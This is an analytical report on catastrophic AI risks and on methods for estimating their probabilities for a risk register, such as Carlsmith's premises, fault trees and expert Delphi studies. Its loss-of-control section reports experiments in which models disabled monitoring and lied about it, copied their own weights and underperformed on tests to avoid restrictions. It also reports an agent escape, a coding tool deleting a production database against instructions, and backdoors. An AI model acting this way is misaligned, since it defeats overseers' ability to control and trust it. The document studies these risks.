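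Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI replied that it runs preparedness exercises but does not treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

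In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

These predictions come from companies with a commercial interest in how people see AI. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that many twentieth-century businesses defended themselves by sowing doubt about the harm they caused, whereas AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks. That is a reason to give their forecasts less weight, but not to discount test results or actual attacks. The rehearsals also seem to have little to do with restoring services such as water, since Curi reports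 that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress.

Competitions and incidents provide better evidence. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, an AI system working alone found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of a break-in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which gives both examples, adds that nobody had yet reported AI carrying out a complete attack by itself. That finding is now out of date, because in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as The Washington Times (2026) recounts.

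None of this cut off an essential service. Curi illustrates how much damage one person can do with the case of a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Such a theft is serious, but far easier than keeping a region without water for a week. Trends in cybercrime are also inconclusive. Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87 percent in a year, but AI seems to have contributed only a little to the wider rise in such attacks.

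Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. It is unclear which side will gain more. Utilities may be slow to benefit because, unlike attackers, they need proof that a tool is reliable before they install it.

### Loss of human control over AI agents

In one scenario, an AI system with wide access to other systems malfunctions or pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. It then avoids or disables monitoring, gains more computing power or authority, and does harm that people fail to stop. Recovery becomes hard once copies are running where nobody can find them, or once shutting the system down would also shut down services that people need.

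According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, humans could lose control of an AI system only if it is able to undermine their control, tends to use that ability, and runs somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Researchers have seen crude versions of this behaviour in laboratories. When given a goal to achieve "at all costs", some models disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. Researchers showed one model files described as its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it copied them to a new server. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

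July's break-in makes it harder to argue that such things happen only in artificial experiments, but escaping from one environment is still far from staying out of everyone's control. To do that, a system would have to plan, hide and resist shutdown for a long time in the real world while people were trying to stop it. The review judged that no system could do this at the end of 2025. It also describes deep disagreement among experts, some of whom think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

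Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes how an AI might help build much more capable versions of itself before people understood them. That would leave less chance of containing a version with harmful goals.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what people mean by "loss of control". They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, but only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate its cost. Four of those ended in human extinction, two in the disruption of national infrastructure, two in engineered pandemics, and one each in war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. Loss of control is therefore an unusual entry on the list, because other entries share most of its outcomes.

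The team placed the 12 scenarios on a graph of severity against persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop. Both axes run from 0 to 100, and the score depends on economic cost:

> score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The scale is logarithmic, so a tenfold increase in cost adds only about 7 points. The national-level threshold between "deviation" and "bounded" loss of control is $1.4 billion, or 62 points, based on a 2011 US figure of $1 billion for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion and scores 71. The four extinction scenarios count as "strict" loss of control, and the other eight are bounded.

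By this standard, known mishaps with AI products are deviations. In one case that Stix and colleagues cite, an AI coding tool deleted a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything.

The degrees are useful, but the graph's two axes show the same information. Stix and colleagues found persistence too hard to estimate separately, so they used the same cost figure for it as for severity. Readers therefore cannot use the graph to distinguish an expensive event that ends quickly from a cheaper one that nobody can stop. A register should include a direct measure of persistence, such as an estimate of how many days people would need to stop the harm.

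They also argue that solving alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals we intend, would not remove the risk, because an ordinary malfunction could trigger a catastrophe once systems have enough access and authority to cause one. They call this condition a "state of vulnerability" and think society will probably reach it, because companies and governments have strong incentives to use AI in important roles. They do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

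In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They assumed that an AI was trying to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate.

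The team thought nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. Pathogens were a plausible threat, but the AI would have to reach the communities that isolated themselves when the pandemic began. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the AI would need to get hundreds of millions of tonnes of them manufactured without inspectors noticing.

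The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any route: the objective of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

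The study's finding is a good reason to think that extinction would be very difficult to cause. It is a much weaker reason to leave loss of control out of a register, because the test was so demanding. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive and would not count. A very capable AI might also find a method that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician did not think of.

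### Military or nuclear escalation involving AI

The catastrophe starts when an AI system misreads events or gives confident but wrong advice during a crisis between armed states. Commanders act on the error, the other side responds, and each round leaves less time for checking. Recovery becomes hard once either side uses a nuclear weapon or believes that a nuclear attack has begun.

This could begin in several ways. Martin describes automated systems that miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence, but also a route that requires no technical error. If governments come to believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate the future, they have more reason to fight while they can still win. An entry should list this second route as a separate variation, since better software would not prevent it.

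The Federation of American Scientists notes that AI is already entering military decision-making and areas that affect nuclear stability, where it could shorten the time available to respond and make failures harder to correct. Automation bias is another concern. In aviation and monitoring work, people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably.

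But labelling data is not much like deciding whether to launch missiles. Commanders have different training from data labellers and far more reason to be careful, and automation bias varies with the task and with how accountable people are for the result. So there is decent evidence that people rely too heavily on automated advice, but very little about whether they would do so in a nuclear crisis. An AI system could also calm a crisis, for example by recognising a false alarm that tired staff had missed.

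The severity is much less uncertain. The RAND team considered a case in which an AI fired all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. They expected some people to survive because humans are so numerous and widely scattered, but they described the result as cataclysmic. Even a small fraction of that exchange would be a society-level harm.

### Seizure of power by a small group using AI

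The catastrophe begins when a few people in a government, an army or an AI company gain exclusive control of very capable AI systems, or secretly alter systems that others rely on. They then use AI for surveillance, persuasion and force, so they depend less on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Recovery becomes hard once no court, army or electorate can remove them.

In the past, anyone who wanted to take over a country needed help from many people, some of whom could refuse or reveal the plan. An AI-assisted takeover belongs on the list because AI could do much of the work those people did.

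The most specific evidence is about tampering, which means interfering with an AI system during development to change how it behaves in use. Someone might insert a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the system's behaviour) or a hidden objective that the system pursues all the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers have already trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. If a ministry, a police force and a bank all used a model with the same hidden objective, whoever inserted it would have covert influence over all three.

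Nobody has shown that this would work in practice. Some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it, while others think hidden objectives will become harder to detect as models improve. The plotters, too, would have to trust a system whose real objectives are hard to check. They would also need a large lead over other companies and governments, which have capable AI of their own.

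However, the group need not start with a plot. Martin describes a government that introduces surveillance to stop people from misusing dangerous AI, then gradually uses it for other purposes. This seems at least as worrying as a secret backdoor because every step can be legal and popular.

### Gradual loss of human influence over the economy and the state

This catastrophe begins when companies and governments give more work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, and because their rivals are doing the same. People then earn less from their work, lose the skills to check what AI does, and matter less to the institutions that once needed them. Recovery becomes hard once the economy cannot run without AI and most people have no means of forcing a change.

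Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI took over most of this work, people might keep the right to vote but have less influence over their governments. This could happen without an attacker or a rogue system.

The first steps are easy to observe. The share of American workers who used general-purpose AI rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent by the middle of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours on their own after three months of using AI support. Several studies have found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Some economists also expect a larger share of income to go to company owners instead of workers.

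The evidence becomes much weaker after that. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment. Earlier waves of automation caused hardship, but many workers later earned considerably more. The review calls the possible effects on whole societies highly speculative and says no methods exist for measuring them. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain.

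That uncertainty is a problem for a register because there may never be a clear event to record. An entry could instead define the harm by a measurable condition, such as a government no longer being able to pay pensions or run its courts without its AI systems.

### Simultaneous failure of AI systems on which many services depend

One possible catastrophe starts when a model that banks, hospitals, utilities and public agencies all use has a hidden fault or receives a bad update. The model makes the same mistake in many places at once, the errors spread to other systems, and too few staff remain who can do the work by hand. Recovery becomes hard once the errors have corrupted the backup records, or once each service is waiting for another to restart.

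Suppose ten banks use ten unrelated systems, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or practically zero. If all ten use the same model and the fault is in the model, the chance is 1 percent. Each bank's own risk is still 1 percent, so a regulator who inspected the banks one at a time could miss the problem. If the software that checks for errors also runs on that model, the same fault may disable the checks too, which would be a common-cause failure.

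The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents that share a model or tools may fail together, and that errors can spread from one agent to another. An attacker could cause a similar failure by hiding instructions in a website or database that many agents read.

A RAND paper on bringing advanced AI into the economy and government opens with a warning from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, about combining "complexity and coupling" with the potential for catastrophe. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody expected, and in a tightly coupled one, the effects arrive too quickly for anyone to step in. A system of AI agents that act on each other's output within seconds could easily be both complex and tightly coupled.

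Evidence from systems in use is still limited. Two companies that use the same model usually give it different instructions, data and permissions, so a fault that ruins one may not affect the other. Developers can also withdraw a bad update. A failure that lasts one afternoon would be expensive and embarrassing, but it would probably not belong in this register. It would be catastrophic only if people could not go back to the old way of working, so we would learn a lot from asking hospitals and banks to work that way for a day.

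### Breakdown of shared knowledge and public trust

One possible catastrophe begins when convincing AI-generated text, images and video become so cheap that they fill the news, search results and official correspondence. People then cannot tell which records are real, stop believing accurate ones as well, and no longer agree on the basic facts of an election, a trial or an epidemic. Recovery becomes hard once there is no source that most people would trust to correct a falsehood.

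Here too, the first steps have good support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews experiments in which AI-generated content could be as effective as human writing at changing people's beliefs. Labelling it as AI-generated did not reliably make it less manipulative, and people who knew a lot about AI were deceived as often as anyone else. Even when no one was trying to deceive them, people who used a chatbot to help them write moved towards the opinions it suggested. Chatbots also tend to agree with what a user already thinks, so people who disagree with each other may each come away with apparent confirmation.

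Experiments in which AI messages persuade people don't show that AI could leave a society unable to agree on facts. The review found documented real-world cases of manipulation with AI, but not widespread use. People ignore most of what they see online, and many distrusted governments and newspapers before chatbots existed, so it is hard to say how much AI has added. AI can also make difficult subjects easier to understand and help people with opposing views have a constructive discussion.

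Severity is especially hard to record because the breakdown itself may not kill anyone. Its worst effects would come through other events, such as an epidemic in which people ignored accurate health advice. An entry could track something narrower, such as the share of voters who accept official election results.

### How one catastrophe makes another likelier

The Federation of American Scientists uses a standard formula from national security, in which risk is threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat covers the people or systems that could do harm, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them, and consequence is the resulting damage. AI may increase all three at once. If it raised each by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high (1.5³). One catastrophe can also raise the risk of another by increasing these factors. For example, a war gives more people a reason to attack a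 power grid, and a failure of monitoring software makes the grid easier to attack.

Links between scenarios matter most for the worst outcomes. Suppose two scenarios each have a 2 percent likelihood over the same period. If they are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.04 percent. If the first would raise the likelihood of the second to 20 percent, the chance of both is 0.4 percent, ten times higher. Estimating each entry separately would miss this increase.

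A catastrophe could also make later ones less likely. A Democratic congressional aide reminded Curi that American politicians had cooperated during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID pandemic, and a serious AI attack might lead to safeguards they would otherwise reject. It might equally lead to the kind of permanent surveillance Martin describes.

The table gives the links that seem most important. They are judgements about mechanisms, and nobody has measured how strong they are.

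| If this happens | These become likelier | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Seizure of power; breakdown of trust | Governments take emergency powers and may keep them; rumours spread about who was responsible |
| Infrastructure attack | Military escalation | A government blames a rival state and retaliates |
| Loss of control over agents | Biological attack; infrastructure attack; military escalation | Agents could cause the same harms as human attackers, or provoke a conflict between states |
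| Military escalation | Infrastructure attack; loss of control | States attack each other's utilities, and armies give AI more authority with fewer checks |
| Seizure of power | Breakdown of trust; gradual loss of influence | Rulers control what people can find out, and need their cooperation less |
| Gradual loss of influence | Seizure of power; loss of control; simultaneous failure | Fewer people are able to refuse orders, check AI systems or run services by hand |
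| Simultaneous failure | Infrastructure attack; breakdown of trust | Security software may fail too, and people lose confidence in official records |
| Breakdown of trust | Seizure of power; military escalation | People cannot agree that a takeover is happening, and leaders may believe false reports of an attack |

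## How can a probability be put on an event with no record?

None of the eight catastrophes has happened, so nobody can estimate their probabilities by counting past cases. The lack of cases rules out some very high estimates, though fewer with AI than people might expect.

### What a quiet record rules out

If an event has the same probability, p, every year, the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 percent, n quiet years would be surprising, so we can treat p as too high. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n comparable years with no events, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly probability is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

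After 100 years without the event, the upper bound on its probability is 3 percent a year. After four years, roughly as long as capable chatbots have been in wide use, the exact bound is 53 percent (the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for short periods). Four years without the event are therefore compatible with a risk of 50 percent a year, and also with no risk at all, because the rule gives only an upper limit.

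A longer record without an event puts a tighter upper bound on its probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets such a bound on the risk of one. They treat this as an exception, because there is little data on most harms from AI.

The rule also needs the years to be comparable. If the expected number of catastrophes doubles every year as models improve, each new year carries more risk than all the earlier years combined (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, and the next is 16). A record with no catastrophes limits the expected total for past years to about 3, so the limit for next year is slightly more than 3 however long the record is, which is too high to be useful. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, makes a similar point about deaths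 caused by AI. A trend fitted to those deaths would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but it would describe current AI rather than the future systems that people worry about.

### Breaking the event into steps

Analysts often have better evidence about parts of a scenario than about the whole, so they can estimate the parts separately and combine them in a tree.

A fault tree works back from a harm to its causes. If the harm requires every cause, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate is used when any one cause is enough. For two independent causes, the probability is then P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), where the subtraction ensures that the case in which both occur is counted only once.

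For the region that loses its water for six days, suppose that over two years an attack has a 10 percent chance of stopping the supply and a faulty software update has a 5 percent chance. The OR gate gives 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.005, or 14.5 percent. If the utility fails to restart the supply in 20 percent of these cases, and outside help falls short in half of those, the AND gate gives 0.145 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 1.5 percent.

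An event tree runs forwards from a starting event and splits wherever things could go more than one way. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of a break-in at the utility. Staff notice 60 percent of break-ins in time to prevent harm, so there is a 15 percent chance of a harmless break-in. Otherwise the supply stops. Staff restore it by hand within a day in 80 percent of those cases, which gives an 8 percent chance of a short outage and a 2 percent chance of a long one. An event tree is more useful than a fault tree for recording severity, because it gives a probability for each outcome.

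Both trees need conditional probabilities: the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. In the water example, one of these is the chance that outside help falls short after the utility has failed to restart its pumps. If the same power cut has closed the fuel stations, tankers cannot run, and that chance might be 90 percent instead of 50. This would raise the final answer from 1.5 to 2.6 percent.

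### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) was an early attempt to apply a conditional chain to an AI catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

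| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
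| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5 percent. Low and high values for the premises give results from about 1 to 40 percent, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that the estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

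The number is now mostly of historical interest. The 65 percent for the first premise reflects a forecast from 2021, and a reader who now considers that premise certain and changes nothing else gets 7.9 percent overall. The probabilities of the other premises should probably change too, because Carlsmith thought 50 years was a long time to learn to control such systems, and there would be less time if they arrived early.

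The format has lasted better. People who disagree with the answer have to say which premise they would change, and later events can provide evidence about a particular premise. For example, Carlsmith expected "warning shots", such as AI systems breaking out of contained environments, to come before any trillion-dollar disaster. He put the fourth premise at only 65 percent partly because people might respond to them adequately. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like a warning shot, so how developers and governments respond to it is evidence about that premise.

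### Where multiplication goes wrong

Critics of this method say that multiplying more steps tends to lower the estimate, because people are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability. Six steps at 80 percent each give 26 percent. If an analyst splits each step in two and again gives every one 80 percent, the result is 7 percent, although the event is no less likely.

Dependence between steps can matter even more. Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of four steps towards disaster has a 90 percent probability, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent probability. Each step averages 50 percent, and multiplying those averages gives about 6 percent. But the right answer is half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.1⁴, which is 33 percent.

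Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so in principle they account for the connections between the premises. In practice, the estimator has to imagine having already seen three things go wrong and infer that control is probably hard. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is difficult and that people may therefore treat the premises as less connected than they are.

The chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore describes the 5 percent as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But the 5 percent is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right, which is a big assumption.

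None of this shows that guessing the final probability directly would be better. As Carlsmith points out, a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. A version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, also gave about 5 percent. This only weakly confirms the original estimate, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of its six premises.

Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that a single average misleads when the uncertainty in a chain of probabilities spans several orders of magnitude, because a few pessimistic combinations can account for most of the average. Bates's best estimate for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, with the risk more likely than not to be below 3 percent. A register that ranks entries by expected harm still needs the average next to the spread, because the pessimistic cases account for most of the expected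 harm.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries combine these trees with estimates of severity in a procedure called probabilistic risk assessment. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, changed it for AI systems, which nobody can easily divide into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also find ways to fail that its designers did not foresee. Their version works roughly like this:

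1. The assessors describe the AI system and its safeguards, set the period, and choose how much detail to go into.
2. They go through a list of the system's features, which covers what it can do, what it knows, what it can access, and which parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same.
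3. They write scenarios that lead from a feature to a harm, including cases where the AI succeeds at something harmful and cases where it fails at something useful.
4. They give each scenario a severity from 1 to 6. The levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents for money and other kinds of harm.
5. They give it a likelihood from 0 to 8, where most levels cover a tenfold range. To do this, they might multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.
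6. A table converts the two scores into a risk level from 0 to 9.
7. If several people are assessing the system, they make their estimates separately, discuss any large differences, and keep the highest estimate that remains.

The utility attack from the example entry, with 120 deaths and a 2 percent likelihood, would have a severity of 2, a likelihood of 7 and a risk level of 5. An event that killed 3.5 million people and had a likelihood between one in ten million and one in a million would also have a risk level of 5.

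Test results can help assessors estimate the likelihood of individual steps. If testers get past a safety filter 30 percent of the time, assessors can use that rate as partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to succeed at the same step. Broad bands also suit weak evidence, since nobody can distinguish a 2 percent risk from a 3 percent one here. However, no likelihood level covers odds between one in 100 million and one in a trillion.

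A bigger problem for a register is that the method is designed to produce high estimates. Teams keep their highest estimate, and the final report shows only the highest risk level for each group of features. This is reasonable for deciding what to investigate, but the results are not best estimates and are not directly comparable with averages from other methods. Wisakanto and colleagues also acknowledge that a thorough assessment takes a lot of expert time, that different assessors may not get the same results, and that nobody can properly validate estimates for events that have never happened.

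### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put dollar figures on nine kinds of attack. The work was led by SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Each model has the same basic form:

> expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

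Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 60 groups, six attempts, 8 percent and $2.5 million, the expected loss rises to $72 million a year. That is 3.6 times as high, although each of the four figures rises by no more than 60 percent.

The team first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. It then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. The team split an attack into steps, multiplied the probabilities of the necessary ones, and used OR gates where any one of several steps would be enough.

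The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. With ten factors and five tasks per test, each person could have had to give 50 sets of estimates, so the team used a language model playing five different experts to estimate all nine scenarios.

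To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible losses. Drawing all the values in each round from the same expert keeps a pessimist's answers together, which accounts for some of the dependence between factors that simple multiplication leaves out.

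With the best AI available in October 2025, seven of the nine risk models gave a higher total risk than without AI. Risk was significantly higher still for an AI that could reliably do every task in both tests. AI has improved a lot since then, so this case may now be closer to reality. No single factor explained most of the increase. AI did not consistently help beginners more than skilled attackers, or the reverse.

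Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and their checks support that advice. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts were also inconsistent, and one gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they ignored the starting value.

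Still, people can eventually check predictions of this kind. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in cybercrime losses and losses stay flat, something in the model is wrong. The method works for cybercrime because analysts can start from actual losses. They have no yearly count of attempted AI-assisted seizures of power to adjust, so every number in the same formula would be a guess.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

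An AI developer might argue that a catastrophe could happen only if three safeguards failed together. If each fails one time in a thousand, and the failures are independent, the probability is one in a billion. But perhaps a single trick defeats all three. The one-in-a-billion figure assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a correction:

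> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the developer's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent if it is flawed. The total risk is then 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the developer's figure of 1 in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. In their own example, Ord and colleagues use a lower risk of 1 in 1,000 for the flawed case and still get a total of just over one in a million.

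A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though mistakes can kill.

They suggest checking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For the developer, the theory might be that an AI system that fails to do something dangerous in tests will also fail to do it in use. The model would include the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If either the theory or the model is inadequate, correct calculations won't make the estimate reliable.

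In general, uncertainty about an argument can lower an estimate as easily as raise it, but one in a billion is so close to zero that almost any alternative is higher. Any argument might be flawed, so a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million, and the total in the example falls to about one in 90 million. Two arguments that share a theory do not give this benefit.

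Physicists faced this problem when people asked whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. When an estimate is that small, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it matters far more than the estimate.

Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed matters much less for larger estimates, and it can lower them. If an argument puts a risk at 5 percent but has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 percent if it is flawed, the total risk is 4.2 percent. The entries to check in a risk register are therefore those whose residual risk looks negligible.

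### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail here. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third way is personal judgement, but forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

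A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Telling them apart reliably would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare risks by a factor of thousands and still appear excellent. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the people who make these forecasts are more worried about AI than most, and they note that some scoring rules penalize underestimates of rare events much more heavily than overestimates.

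Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom, such as by restricting the release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts in research or private decisions, or to forecasts of more measurable things, such as AI's economic effects. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

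*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. It discusses the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, who had no large statistical trials either. Hickman (2024), writing from the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities make it possible to see who predicts AI progress well, and can be used alongside scenario planning. This is a good argument for forecasting AI progress, but it does not answer the point about rare events.

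A reader commenting below the original essay made an objection that seems harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know which policies increase it. A policymaker who refuses to use numbers still has to judge how likely the harm is, but does so less openly.

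Another reader points out that companies make their AI systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so it is unclear what the risk "without mitigation" means. This is another reason to list the safeguards that an estimate assumes.

On the whole, Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about extinction but much less so about most entries in a risk register. Their examples of missing evidence do not apply to the early steps of an attack on a utility, since analysts can count break-ins and test whether staff can run pumps by hand. Measures against these harms are also often cheap and restrict nobody. Suppose training those staff costs $2 million and would prevent $500 million of damage in an attack. The training pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above 0.4 percent, even before counting lives saved. If estimates of that chance run from 0.5 to 5 percent, the training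 is worthwhile whichever estimate is right. If they run from 0.01 to 5 percent, the decision depends on which is right, and it may be worth paying for better evidence first.

### How to record a range

The likelihood field should include enough for a reader to see where the number came from and how far to trust it. For the utility attack, it might read:

> The best estimate is a 2 percent chance that an AI-assisted attack will leave at least a million people without power and water for three days or more before the end of 2028. The range is 0.3 to 8 percent, with 80 percent confidence. Five named estimators used an event tree and assumed the safeguards in place in December 2026. The best evidence is yearly counts of break-ins. The weakest step is whether staff can restore supplies by hand, which nobody has tested. There is an estimated 20 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw.

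An 80 percent range around a probability needs a clear definition, because a one-off event either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome reveals its "true" probability. One workable definition is the range that the estimators think has an 80 percent chance of containing their own estimate after six more months of study. Someone can then check that prediction by asking them again.

Estimators should list the chance of a serious flaw on its own line, because they usually assume the tree is right when they give a range. They should also say whether the best estimate already allows for a flaw, so that nobody applies the correction twice.

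Some entries will have estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000, with no evidence to choose between them. For these, it is better to leave the best estimate blank, publish the range, and state the probability above which each planned measure would be worth its cost.

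## What do experts say when asked to rank AI risks?

Most surveys ask specialists how dangerous AI is as a whole, which is little help in deciding which risk in a register to work on first. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of risk separately, using the categories of the AI Risk Repository. Their answers produce a ranking, but the order is much less certain than it looks.

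### How a Delphi study works

The team used the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Participants first answer alone and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and let people revise. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others. Reading each other's reasons also exposes disagreements that are only misunderstandings, such as two people using different definitions of a weapon. The main danger is that people revise towards the middle of the spread without being persuaded by the reasons.

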